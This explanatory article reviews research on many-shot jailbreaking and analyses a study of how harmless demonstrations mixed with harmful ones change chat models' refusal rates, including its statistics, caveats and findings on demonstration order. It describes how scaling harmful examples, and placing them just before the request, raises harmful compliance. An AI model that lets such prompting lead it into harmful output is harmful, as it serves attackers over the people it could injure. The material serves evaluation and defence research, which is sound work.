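# Harmless examples mixed with harmful ones in a prompt: their effect on a model's refusals

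## Demonstrations, refusal and the question about harmless examples

Developers train chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for harmful help. Whether a model refuses also depends on what else is in the prompt. A prompt can contain examples, which are exchanges where a user asks for something and an assistant replies. When those examples show an assistant answering harmful requests, many models become more likely to answer the next one. The same prompt can also contain harmless examples, such as a grammar question with a helpful reply. It is hard to predict whether these will weaken refusal further, strengthen it or make no difference.

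### How a chat model reads a prompt

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply ends. A base model, which has completed only the first and longest phase of training, on a huge body of text, continues whatever it receives. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference that later training makes. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied the right name, then continued with stray dates and scraps of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

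Part of that further training teaches the model a format. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) explain in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that almost all chat models accept text under three roles: *system* for standing instructions, *user* for the person asking and *assistant* for the model's replies. Special tokens usually mark where each role begins. The model learns to treat the roles differently because their training data differ. User text may contain rude words, errors and harmful requests, while assistant text usually shows an assistant that follows instructions and keeps within its limits. A prompt full of misbehaving assistant turns is therefore unlike most of what the model was trained on.

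Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who connect their software to Claude, explains that the programmer sends the full conversation with every request and can include earlier assistant turns that Claude did not write. A shop could use this to show the model two or three invented customer enquiries with replies in the tone it wants.

That works because of in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. The examples don't change the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so the effect lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt. Ackerman and Panickssery illustrate it with a list of English words, each followed by its French translation. The model translates the next English word without being told to. In one of their own tests, each example paired a string of ones and zeros with the matching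 string of "odds" and "evens". The prompt never stated the rule, and performance improved with more examples, up to a point. Researchers often call each example a "shot", hence the terms zero-shot, few-shot and many-shot.

### What refusal training aims at

Refusal comes from post-training, which is everything developers do to turn a base model into a usable assistant. The Allen Institute for AI applied the three methods relevant here one after another to its Olmo 3 models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). It released the intermediate versions as well as the finished ones, so outsiders can test the same model before and after a given stage.

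Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The model trains on example conversations with good replies, and each training step makes the next token of those replies more probable. If the example reply to a harmful request is a refusal, the model learns to refuse similar requests.

Preference optimization uses pairs of whole replies, with one marked as better and the other as worse. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict which replies people prefer, and then tune the chat model to score well with it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it, tunes the chat model directly on pairs of "chosen" and "rejected" replies. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) creates such pairs for refusal by sampling three answers from the model to each harmful prompt.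 When these include both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the refusal becomes the chosen reply and the unsafe answer the rejected one. Unlike SFT on refusals, a DPO pair therefore also shows the model what to avoid.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scorer grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. RLHF is a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model as the scorer. A newer form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the reward model with a fixed rule, such as checking whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Olmo 3's developers apply RLVR last, after SFT and DPO.

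Training aims for a model that declines harmful requests and answers harmless ones, including those that merely sound alarming. Researchers call refusing harmless requests over-refusal, and they test for it separately because a model that refused everything would pass any test made only of harmful requests. Ackerman and Panickssery, for example, tested their model on 200 requests that deserve refusal and 200 benign ones that other models had often misjudged. So an assistant turn that helpfully answers a harmless question shows the behavior that training aims for.

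### Three kinds of demonstration

A *demonstration* is an example request and response placed in the prompt before the request the model has to answer. The table shows the kinds of demonstration in schematic form.

| Kind | Request | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Benign demonstration | How do I get limescale out of a kettle? | Boil a mixture of water and vinegar in it, let it stand, then rinse. |
| Harmful demonstration | Something a safety-trained model should decline | An answer that goes along with the request |
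| Refusal demonstration | Something a safety-trained model should decline | "I can't help with that." |

The assistant complies in both benign and harmful demonstrations, so they share a surface pattern. Refusal demonstrations contain the same kind of request as harmful ones, but the assistant refuses. Some experiments use demonstrations that fit none of these types, such as a harmless question with an insulting answer.

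### Many-shot jailbreaking

Jailbreaking a model means getting it to produce what its safety training should make it withhold. Researchers had already tried this with a handful of harmful demonstrations when context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, were small. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a post for general readers, a typical window held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, roughly the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some held a million or more, enough for hundreds of demonstrations.

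In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) measured how models responded to prompts containing a long fictitious dialogue in which an assistant readily answers harmful requests, followed by a new request of the kind a model would normally refuse. They sent the whole dialogue as a single prompt. This required API access, because ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert invented history.

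Five demonstrations had no effect on Claude 2.0, Anthropic's model of 2023, while 256 consistently led it to give harmful responses. The test requests covered violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination and regulated goods, and the share of harmful responses was still rising at the longest prompts, which were nearly 70,000 tokens. Other models were also affected. On a set of yes/no questions about malign personality traits, around 128 demonstrations were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B all give the undesirable answers.

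Counting successful attacks tells a researcher little while nearly all of them fail, so Anil and colleagues also measured how probable a given harmful response was, whether or not the model went on to produce it. The results followed a power law:

−E[log P(harmful response | n demonstrations)] = C·n^(−α) + K

- P is the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful response after a prompt with n harmful demonstrations.
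- E stands for the average over many test requests. The minus sign turns the logarithm, which is negative for any probability below one, into a positive number, so a *lower* value on the left means a *more* likely harmful response.
- C sets the height of the curve. Anil and colleagues call it the intercept and read it as a measure of how resistant the model is before demonstrations have had much effect.
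- α, the exponent, sets how fast the curve falls as n grows, and so measures the speed of in-context learning.
- K is the floor that the curve approaches when n becomes very large. With K above zero, the harmful response never becomes certain, however long the prompt.

When K is zero, the law plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes, with slope −α. Suppose K is 0, α is 0.5, and a harmful response has a probability of 1 in 10,000 after 16 demonstrations. Quadrupling the demonstrations to 64 halves the negative log-probability, which raises the probability to 1 in 100. Quadrupling them again, to 256, raises it to 1 in 10. The curve is smooth throughout, but someone who only counts successes would see almost none at first and then a steep rise. A small α stretches that rise over far longer prompts, whereas a larger C mostly postpones it. Training in these experiments raised C, which sets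 the intercept, and left α largely unchanged, so it mostly postponed the rise.

Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve when they gave models demonstrations of tasks unrelated to safety, such as trivia and logic questions. They took this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking works by the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning, and warned that, if so, it might be hard to build a defence without damaging a useful ability. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because two processes can follow curves of the same shape for different reasons. The team left tests of the mechanism to later work.

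All these figures describe models from 2023 and early 2024, which their developers have since replaced several times, and Anthropic had already put some mitigations in place when it published. The basic effect also appears in later models, though not uniformly. Ackerman and Panickssery found the same power law in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, and then flattened its slope with targeted fine-tuning. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), which covers models that take images as well as text, reports that attack success still rises with the number of harmful demonstrations for GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5, among others. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that one fixed safety demonstration at the end of the prompt substantially lowers the success rate. A current model may therefore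 respond to harmful demonstrations strongly or barely at all, and the only way to find out is to test that model.

### "Comply", or "comply with harmful requests"?

Many-shot jailbreaking shows that a model learns something from harmful demonstrations, but not what it learns. The model may learn a broad rule, that the assistant in this conversation does as the user asks, or a narrower one, that it answers harmful requests. A prompt with only harmful demonstrations fits both rules equally well.

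One experiment by Anil and colleagues comes close to answering this question. They tested Claude 2.0 on requests about deception after showing it demonstrations from other harmful categories. Demonstrations about discrimination alone did not transfer to deception requests. A mix from every category except deception did, and worked as well as the standard prompt. So the model could generalise to a new kind of harm if the examples were varied enough. But all the examples were harmful, so the result cannot show whether the model generalised only to other harmful requests or to requests of any kind.

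Benign demonstrations can help show which rule the model learns. If it learns the broad rule, a helpful answer about limescale is more evidence for that rule, so benign demonstrations should make harmful compliance more likely. If it learns the narrow rule, the limescale answer isn't evidence for it, since the model would have given that answer anyway. The answer might even be evidence against the narrow rule, as a sign that the assistant in this conversation is the ordinary, well-behaved one. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) ran a controlled test of this on four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and found that the result differs from one model to another.

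"Dilution", the usual word for such effects, is ambiguous. It can mean that harmless examples weaken the attack, so the model refuses more often, or that they weaken the model's refusal, so it refuses less often. Dai and Patel use "dilution" when refusals increase and "amplification" when they decrease. The longer name *attack dilution* is clearer. It means that harmless examples lower the harmful compliance rate, while *amplification* means that they raise it.

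The *harmful compliance rate* is the share of harmful test requests that the model does not refuse, so a vague or useless answer counts the same as a dangerous one. The *zero-demonstration baseline* is this rate when the prompt contains only the test request. The *harmful fraction*, written φ, is the share of demonstrations that are harmful, so 8 harmful and 24 benign demonstrations give φ = 0.25.

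The effect of benign demonstrations is easier to isolate when the number of harmful demonstrations is held constant, because a low φ can result either from adding benign demonstrations or from replacing harmful ones with them. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model given a prompt with 32 harmful demonstrations complies with 60% of harmful test requests. Adding 32 benign demonstrations brings φ to 0.5. If compliance then falls to 40%, that is attack dilution; if it rises to 70%, that is amplification. Replacing 16 of the harmful demonstrations with benign ones also brings φ to 0.5, but a fall in compliance would then be ambiguous, because the loss of half the harmful demonstrations could explain it on its own. When a prompt contains no harmful demonstrations, the comparison is with the zero-demonstration baseline.

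## How the number of benign and harmful examples changes compliance

Dai and Patel ran two main experiments on the same four models. In the first, they kept the total number of demonstrations constant and changed how many were harmful. In the second, they kept the number of harmful demonstrations constant and added benign ones, so only the second isolates the effect of the benign ones. Adding benign demonstrations made Llama and Gemma refuse more often and made no clear difference to OLMo. GPT-OSS may have refused very slightly less often.

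### Models, test requests and judge

The models are Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the Allen Institute's OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Google DeepMind's Gemma-4-31B-IT. The number before the "B" is the parameter count in billions. Because the four models differ in size, age and training, the results can show that they respond differently but not which of these differences is responsible.

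The test used 1,404 harmful requests from three public benchmarks: HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the harmful part of the WildGuard test set. The researchers sent each request twice in every condition, with a new random draw of demonstrations each time, so each condition produced 2,808 replies. They kept the test requests separate from the pools that supplied the demonstrations.

The researchers took the requests for the harmful demonstrations from RedTeam-2K, a collection of about 2,000, and used a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, to pick out the 1,492 that were explicitly harmful. The requests in the standard benign demonstrations came from UltraChat, a collection of general conversation. An "abliterated" GPT-OSS-20B, a copy altered so that it no longer refuses, wrote the replies for both kinds. Using one model for both is a sensible precaution, because the benign and harmful replies then don't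 differ in authorship. But it also means that GPT-OSS-20B was tested with demonstrations written by a near copy of itself, while the other three models were not.

Each demonstration appeared as an earlier turn of the conversation, with its request and reply together cut to 2,000 characters. The benign demonstrations came first, then the harmful ones, then the test request.

Dai and Patel used WildGuard, a model that classifies requests and replies for safety, to classify each reply as a refusal or compliance. They told it that the request was harmful, then compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" as answers to whether the reply was a refusal. They counted the reply as a refusal if "yes" was more probable and as compliance otherwise. This is a reasonable way to study refusal, but because useless answers also count as compliance, it probably overstates how much usable harmful material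 the models produced. It would also miss changes in the quality of the answers, for example if benign demonstrations made a model answer just as often but more vaguely.

The judge can make mistakes. Anil and colleagues tested their own refusal classifier on 2,000 hand-labelled examples and found it about 98% accurate. Dai and Patel report no such check on their own replies. If the judge erred equally often in every condition, that would mostly shrink the measured differences between conditions. The bigger problem would be if the demonstrations changed how a model words its replies and the judge was less accurate on some wordings than others.

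With no demonstrations, GPT-OSS complied with 10.3% of the test requests, OLMo with 15.7%, Gemma with 22.4% and Llama with 33.8%.

A gap of more than about four percentage points between two conditions is unlikely to be chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a yes/no rate p over n independent questions as √(p(1−p)/n). For a rate of 50% and 2,808 replies, this is 0.9 points. If the two replies to each request always agreed, there would be only 1,404 independent observations, and the standard error would be 1.3 points. The four-point threshold is based on this larger, more cautious figure.

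### Three hypotheses about what counts

Dai and Patel compared three hypotheses about which demonstrations affect compliance. They write N_h for the number of harmful demonstrations, N_b for the number of benign ones and N for the total.

The *total-count hypothesis* corresponds to the broad rule that the assistant does what the user asks. Benign and harmful demonstrations then affect compliance equally, so only their total number, N, matters. The *harmful-count hypothesis* corresponds to the narrow rule that the assistant answers harmful requests, so compliance depends only on the number of harmful demonstrations, N_h. The *joint-count hypothesis* lets both numbers affect compliance, with different weights, so it covers both amplification and attack dilution.

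| Hypothesis | Same total, more of it harmful | Same number of harmful demonstrations, benign ones added |
|---|---|---|
| Total count | Compliance stays flat | Compliance rises, as if the additions were harmful |
| Harmful count | Compliance rises | Compliance stays flat |
| Joint count, amplification | Compliance rises if harmful demonstrations weigh more | Compliance rises |
| Joint count, attack dilution | Compliance rises | Compliance falls |

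The researchers started by assuming the total-count hypothesis was true. After rejecting it, they tested the harmful-count hypothesis against the joint-count hypothesis.

### Changing the mix while the total stays the same

In the first experiment, the prompts contained 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 demonstrations. For each total, Dai and Patel set the fraction of harmful demonstrations, φ, to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Compliance generally rose with φ in Llama, OLMo and Gemma, but stayed low throughout in GPT-OSS.

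They then applied a chi-squared test at each total. The test assumes that all five mixes have the same underlying compliance rate and calculates how many compliant replies and refusals each mix should then produce. It squares the difference between each observed and expected count, divides by the expected count and adds up the results. A large sum means that a single shared rate explains the counts poorly. Because they ran six tests per model, one for each total, they lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/6, or about 0.0083. With five mixes, the sum must exceed about 13.7 to be significant.

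Llama, OLMo and Gemma passed the significance test at every total number of demonstrations, usually by a wide margin. At 32 demonstrations, the p-value was about 10⁻¹⁸⁰ for Llama, 10⁻⁴⁹ for OLMo and 10⁻²²⁰ for Gemma. GPT-OSS passed at 8, 32, 64 and 128 demonstrations but not at 4 or 16. The paper's discussion omits the result at 8, although its table lists a p-value of 5.4 × 10⁻⁴, well under the threshold. The researchers concluded that all four models distinguish benign from harmful demonstrations.

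For GPT-OSS, a statistically significant result doesn't imply a large effect. With 2,808 replies per group and compliance near 10%, the test would give a significant result if just one mix differed from the other four by about two and a half percentage points. The test also ignores direction and order, so it would give the same p-value if compliance went up and down between mixes instead of rising with φ.

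This experiment also cannot show what effect benign demonstrations have, because the total is fixed and each added benign demonstration replaces a harmful one. As the table above shows, the harmful-count hypothesis and attack dilution predict the same result for it.

Some prompts from the first experiment do allow a fair comparison. Prompts with 16 demonstrations (all harmful), 32 (half harmful) and 64 (a quarter harmful) each contain 16 harmful demonstrations, but they contain 0, 16 and 48 benign ones, respectively. The second experiment makes this kind of comparison directly.

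*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) uses the same design for a different task, finding the harmful sentences in a long text. It keeps the number of harmful sentences constant and adds only harmless ones. The paper also uses the term "dilution", but to mean that Llama 3 became worse at finding the harmful sentences. This result doesn't show whether a model would refuse more or less.

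### Adding benign demonstrations to a fixed number of harmful ones

For the second experiment Dai and Patel used 8, 16 or 32 harmful demonstrations and varied the number of benign ones. Compliance clearly fell in Llama and Gemma as benign demonstrations accumulated, and stayed roughly level in OLMo and GPT-OSS. To measure the trend they fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes/no outcomes, to all the replies from each model:

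logit P = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1)

- P is the probability that the model complies with a harmful test request.
- logit P is the logarithm of the odds, P/(1 − P). A probability of 50% means odds of 1, and a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25.
- β₀ sets the overall level.
- β₁ measures the effect of harmful demonstrations and β₂ the effect of benign ones. Adding 1 inside each logarithm lets the equation handle prompts with none.

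A β₂ near zero supports the harmful-count hypothesis, a negative β₂ means attack dilution, and a positive β₂ means amplification. Each model's regression used about 42,000 replies, with 2,808 per condition, which implies fifteen combinations of the number of harmful examples (N_h) and benign examples (N_b).

| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | β₂ | p-value | Odds of compliance after adding 31 benign demonstrations |
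|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | 6.9 × 10⁻¹²³ | multiplied by 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁷⁵ | multiplied by 0.50 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 | 0.11 | multiplied by 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | 0.011 | multiplied by 1.12 |

The last column follows from the equation if "log" means the natural logarithm. Suppose Llama complies with half the harmful requests when the prompt contains some harmful demonstrations and no benign ones, so its odds of complying are 1. Adding 31 benign demonstrations takes N_b + 1 from 1 to 32, and the natural logarithm of 32 is 3.47. Multiplying that by −0.178 gives −0.62, so the odds fall to e^(−0.62), or 0.54, which is a probability of about 35%.

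Starting from the same 50%, Gemma's compliance would fall to about 33% and OLMo's to 49%. GPT-OSS rarely complies, so 10% is a more realistic starting point for it, and its compliance would rise from there to about 11%. The effect would still be small from a 50% start, with compliance rising only to 53%.

Dai and Patel don't state the base of their logarithm. Statistical software usually defaults to natural logarithms, but with base 10, Llama's compliance would fall only to 43% in the same example. The base doesn't affect the signs or the p-values.

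The paper also doesn't report β₁, so readers can't calculate how many benign demonstrations it takes to cancel out one harmful one. That number would be the most useful one for anyone who wanted to use benign examples as protection.

In this equation, every doubling of N_b + 1 has the same proportional effect on the odds, a cut of about 12% for Llama. The first benign demonstration therefore has as much effect as the sixteen that take the number from 15 to 31. This pattern follows from the equation the researchers chose, and a regression of this form would produce it even if the first few benign demonstrations had no effect. The pattern may still be roughly right, since the effect of demonstrations often levels off.

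The study's abstract changed along with its findings. An earlier version, which still appears on Capital One's page *LLM reasoning and agentic safety at ICML 2026* (2026), mentions only that benign examples can increase refusals. In the final version, Dai and Patel, who both work at the bank, write that benign examples can increase or decrease refusals, depending on the model. The final version describes the regression results more accurately, although the evidence is much stronger for one direction than for the other.

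### How firm the estimates are

The tests behind these p-values treat the replies as independent, but the same 1,404 requests appear twice in every condition. Miller explains that this kind of repetition has two opposite effects.

On the one hand, two answers to the same question tend to agree. Anyone who counts them as independent will think that a rate is more precise than it is. On the other hand, using the same questions in two conditions makes the *difference* between the conditions more precise. Some requests are easy to get an answer to and some are nearly impossible, and if both conditions contain the same ones, that variation cancels out. Miller's formula for the standard error of such a paired difference is:

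SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2·SE_A·SE_B·r)

Here r is the correlation across questions between the scores in conditions A and B. If the two conditions have equal standard errors and r is 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. An analysis without pairing misses this reduction, so its p-values may be too large. The published p-values could therefore be either too small or too large.

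*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired comparison from two models to several with repeated-measures analysis of variance, which separates differences between questions from differences between models. It also covers mixed models, which give each group of related questions its own starting level. A natural way to reanalyse this experiment would be to use a mixed model that treats all the replies to one test request as a group.

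The p-values come from a Wald test, which divides a coefficient by its standard error and checks how far the ratio is from zero. They correspond to ratios of about 24 for Llama, 28 for Gemma and 2.5 for GPT-OSS. A ratio of 1.96 is enough for significance at the 0.05 level, so the GPT-OSS result depends most on the exact p-value.

Miller found that on three tests whose questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage, correcting for the grouping made the standard errors between 1.1 and 3 times as large. The grouping in the regression is of a different kind, so this range is only a rough guide to how far off its standard errors could be. But if the true standard errors were three times as large as the reported ones, the ratios for Llama and Gemma would still be about 8 and 9. The result for GPT-OSS would disappear if its standard error were only about 30% larger.

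The significance threshold for the GPT-OSS result was also lenient. Dai and Patel corrected for multiple tests in the first experiment but used an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 in the regression. Dividing this by four, for the four models, gives 0.0125, and the GPT-OSS p-value of 0.011 is just below that. The evidence for attack dilution in Llama and Gemma is therefore solid for this set-up, but the evidence for amplification in GPT-OSS is weak and needs replication.

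Dai and Patel conclude that OLMo's compliance depends only on the number of harmful demonstrations. The non-significant result for benign demonstrations can't establish this on its own, because a small or noisy study could also miss a real effect. But the estimate is precise. The p-value implies a 95% interval for β₂ of roughly −0.026 to +0.003, so adding 31 benign demonstrations would change a 50% compliance rate to between 48% and 50%. If the reported precision is roughly right, benign demonstrations had very little effect on OLMo's compliance on average.

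The regression estimates only the average effect of benign demonstrations across harmful counts, because it has no interaction term. Such a term, a coefficient multiplied by log(N_h + 1) × log(N_b + 1), would let the effect of benign demonstrations depend on the number of harmful ones. Without it, the equation gives 31 benign demonstrations the same effect on the odds whether there are 8 harmful ones or 32. Benign demonstrations could plausibly matter more when there are few harmful ones. For OLMo, they could even weaken refusal slightly at one harmful count and strengthen it slightly at another, and these effects could average out to zero. Every prompt in the regression includes harmful demonstrations, so β₂ doesn't measure the effect of benign demonstrations on their own.

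These results apply only to prompts that put the benign demonstrations first and the harmful ones right before the test request. Later demonstrations have more influence in most of these models, so β₂ might well be different if the order were reversed.

Finally, adding 31 exchanges makes a prompt much longer. Dai and Patel didn't test adding the same amount of neutral text, so the regression can't separate the effect of helpful answers to harmless requests from the effect of length. Other research has found that long harmless context can weaken refusal by itself. If that also happens in Llama and Gemma, the protective effect of the benign demonstrations' content would be larger than β₂ suggests, because the added length would have offset some of it.

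### Compared with no demonstrations at all

A model that shows attack dilution may still be less safe than it was before the attack. Checking this requires a comparison with the zero-demonstration baseline, and by that comparison Llama and Gemma differ greatly even though their β₂ values are close.

Dai and Patel compared prompts of 64 demonstrations with a baseline of no demonstrations. With 16 harmful demonstrations, in which an assistant answers a harmful request, and 48 benign ones, Llama's compliance with harmful requests was about 23%, or 10.5 points below its baseline. Compliance was 7 points above the baseline with 32 of each, and 17 points above with 48 harmful and 16 benign.

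A drop of 10.5 points is much too large to be noise, even if the two replies to each request count as one. It can't come from a lack of harmful demonstrations, because the baseline prompt has none either. Something about the 48 benign exchanges, or about having a long conversation before the request, made Llama more cautious than it was with the baseline prompt.

Llama complied 23% of the time with 16 harmful and 48 benign demonstrations. The regression implies that this rate would be about 38% with the same 16 harmful demonstrations and no benign ones, though Dai and Patel don't report the measured rate for that prompt. That estimate is only about four points above the baseline, so Llama may have fallen below its baseline partly because the harmful demonstrations hadn't raised its compliance much.

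In this arrangement, Gemma's compliance stayed above its baseline of 22.4% with no demonstrations. With 16 harmful and 48 benign demonstrations, it complied with 51.1% of the test requests, 28.7 points above the baseline. Another part of the paper's appendix reports gains of 33.6 to 41.9 points across the three mixes, which doesn't fit with the 51.1% figure. The paper doesn't explain the mismatch. On either figure, Gemma complied with harmful requests at more than twice the baseline rate, although three quarters of the demonstrations were harmless.

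So the same statistical label describes two different practical outcomes. With Llama, an attacker who added enough harmless exchanges to the prompt would have succeeded less often than by sending the harmful request alone. With Gemma, the harmless exchanges would have made the attack somewhat less successful, but it would still have worked far better than the request alone.

### Does the kind of harmless request matter?

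Besides being harmless, UltraChat requests differ from harmful ones in subject, phrasing and length, and a model could in principle respond to any of these differences. Dai and Patel therefore repeated the first experiment, with its fixed total, using two other sources of benign requests.

One source of harmless demonstrations was OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful, which researchers use to test for over-refusal. Its requests are close in subject to the harmful demonstrations. For the other source, GPT-OSS-120B rewrote each of the 1,492 harmful requests as a harmless one with the same general sentence structure. For example, a question about building a bomb became one about building a PC. The researchers cut these rewritten demonstrations to 1,500 characters instead of 2,000 to make them closer in length to the harmful ones.

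In Llama, OLMo and Gemma, compliance rose with the harmful fraction, whichever source the benign demonstrations came from. The chi-squared test passed the corrected threshold at every total number of demonstrations, except for OLMo with four demonstrations when the benign ones came from OR-Bench (p = 0.047), an exception the paper's discussion doesn't mention. This is good evidence that these three models respond to whether the demonstrated request is actually harmful. A model that responded only to alarming subjects would have treated the OR-Bench demonstrations like harmful ones, and a model that responded only to sentence structure or length would have treated the rewrites like harmful ones.

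The results for GPT-OSS are less tidy. The table gives its p-values, which have to be below 0.0083 to pass.

| Number of demonstrations | UltraChat | OR-Bench | Harmless rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.00054 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.035 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| 32 | 0.00087 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 0.0000063 | 0.0051 | 0.032 |
| 128 | 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ | 9.1 × 10⁻²⁷ | 0.23 |

With the rewrites, GPT-OSS did not pass at any total number of demonstrations. Dai and Patel attribute this to the model's general robustness, since neither kind of demonstration affects it much. That explanation fits most of the table but not the last row, where the mix of 128 demonstrations made a clear difference with UltraChat and OR-Bench but no detectable one with the rewrites. A uniformly robust model should have shown little difference in any of the three columns.

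Length could explain this. If the benign demonstrations from UltraChat and OR-Bench were longer than the harmful ones, then at a fixed total, prompts with more benign demonstrations were also longer. At 128 demonstrations of up to 2,000 characters, a prompt could run to 256,000 characters, so even a modest difference per demonstration would add up. The rewrites are closer in length to the harmful demonstrations, so they would remove most of that difference. OLMo's results also changed at 128 demonstrations. With UltraChat and OR-Bench, the evidence for a difference between mixes became much weaker than at 64, but with the rewrites it continued to grow stronger. This doesn't prove that length is the cause, because the rewrites also resemble the harmful requests in structure. It does weaken the claim that all four models distinguish demonstrations by harmfulness, since the only evidence for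 GPT-OSS comes from UltraChat and OR-Bench, where the match is looser.

Dai and Patel used these controls only in the experiment with a fixed total, where benign demonstrations replace harmful ones. The β₂ values come from the other experiment, with benign demonstrations from UltraChat alone. There is therefore good evidence that benign and harmful demonstrations affect Llama, OLMo and Gemma differently, whatever the source. It is still unknown whether benign demonstrations from OR-Bench or the rewrites would also dilute an attack on Llama and Gemma, and by how much. Harmless requests that sound alarming might be better or worse than small talk at showing a model which requests to refuse.

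### Harmful examples from one topic and from many

Even when all the demonstrations of compliance in a prompt are harmful, their effect depends on the topics they cover. In 2024, Anil and colleagues found that demonstrations about discrimination did not carry over to requests about deception, but a varied mix of harmful demonstrations did.

This is inconsistent with the total-count hypothesis. The assistant complies in every demonstration about discrimination, so if the model were learning a general rule of compliance, those demonstrations should have increased compliance with requests about deception too. The simplest form of the harmful-count hypothesis is also inadequate, because narrow and varied prompts with the same number of harmful demonstrations can have very different effects. Compliance depends on how varied the demonstrations are as well as on N_h.

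Narrow demonstrations were shown to fail for only one pair of topics, discrimination and deception, and they might still transfer between topics that are much closer. The varied demonstrations were also less successful in other tests. Anil and colleagues repeated the test for each of their four categories of harmful request, always leaving the target category out of the demonstrations. The attack was weaker than the standard one in most categories, but it still grew steadily stronger as they added demonstrations.

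If examples of discrimination alone don't lead a model to help with deception, there is little reason to expect harmless examples, such as how to descale a kettle, to do so, since they are even less similar to the harmful test request. That fits the lack of any clear amplification in Llama, Gemma and OLMo. It doesn't explain why benign demonstrations lower compliance in two of them, since irrelevant examples should have no effect.

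The variety of topics among the harmful demonstrations also affects how widely the β₂ values apply. Dai and Patel drew theirs at random from a mixed collection, so their prompts were closer to the varied kind, whereas a real conversation is more likely to stay on one subject. Neither study combined harmful demonstrations from a single topic with benign ones from many, which would test whether varied benign demonstrations can supply the breadth that the discrimination examples lacked.

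## How the order of the examples matters

In the experiments on counts, the benign demonstrations always came first and the harmful ones last, right before the test request. Dai and Patel also ran a smaller, exploratory experiment in which they changed only the order of the demonstrations. The order made a large difference in Llama, OLMo and Gemma. With 32 benign and 32 harmful demonstrations, Gemma's compliance varied by about 35 percentage points depending on the position of the harmful ones.

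### The five arrangements

Each prompt contained 64 demonstrations, of which a quarter, half or three quarters were harmful. (The paper's main text gives 64 as the number of harmful demonstrations, but the appendix gives it as the total, which fits the 32 benign and 32 harmful ones in the main result.) The table shortens each arrangement to eight demonstrations, with H for harmful and B for benign. The test request comes after the last letter.

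| Arrangement | Order of the demonstrations | Dai and Patel's name |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful last | B B B B H H H H | Suffix |
| Harmful first | H H H H B B B B | Prefix |
| Harmful in the middle | B B H H H H B B | Middle |
| Alternating | H B H B H B H B | Interleave |
| Random (one possible draw) | B H H B H B B H | Random |

### Equal numbers of benign and harmful demonstrations

With 32 harmless and 32 harmful demonstrations, compliance in Llama, OLMo and Gemma was highest when the harmful ones came last. It was lower with the alternating and random orders, which gave similar results, and lowest with the middle and harmful-first orders, whose results were nearly identical. The gap between harmful-last and harmful-first was about 35 points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo. For GPT-OSS, all five orders were within one or two points of each other. Dai and Patel report no significance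 test for order, but the gaps in the other three models are at least three times the four points that chance could plausibly produce.

None of the three hypotheses about counts can explain this, since they all predict the same compliance in all five orders.

The middle and harmful-first orders give matching results even though the harmful demonstrations are in different places. If absolute position mattered, for example because models gave extra weight to the start of a prompt, the results should differ. In both orders, at least the last 16 exchanges before the request are benign. Most of the drop in compliance therefore seems to come with the first 16 benign exchanges after the harmful ones, with another 16 adding little. The results could also match by coincidence, if an advantage from being at the very start offset the greater distance from the request, but the same coincidence would have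 to occur in three models.

The mix of the last several exchanges appears to affect compliance more than the final exchange alone. With equal numbers of harmful and benign demonstrations, the alternating order starts with a harmful one and therefore ends with a benign one, yet it produced more compliance than the middle and harmful-first orders.

### When one kind outnumbers the other

When the numbers of harmful and benign demonstrations are unequal, the alternating order ends with a long run of the more numerous kind, because Dai and Patel alternated the two until one ran out and then added the rest of the other. With 16 harmful and 48 benign demonstrations, the prompt ends with 33 benign exchanges in a row. With 48 harmful and 16 benign ones, it ends with 32 harmful exchanges in a row, which makes it very similar to the harmful-last order.

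The next table gives the number of benign exchanges between the last harmful demonstration and the test request for each of the five orders. These numbers follow from the orders' definitions, and the random row gives the average over all possible shuffles.

| Arrangement | A quarter harmful (φ = 0.25) | Half harmful (φ = 0.5) | Three quarters harmful (φ = 0.75) |
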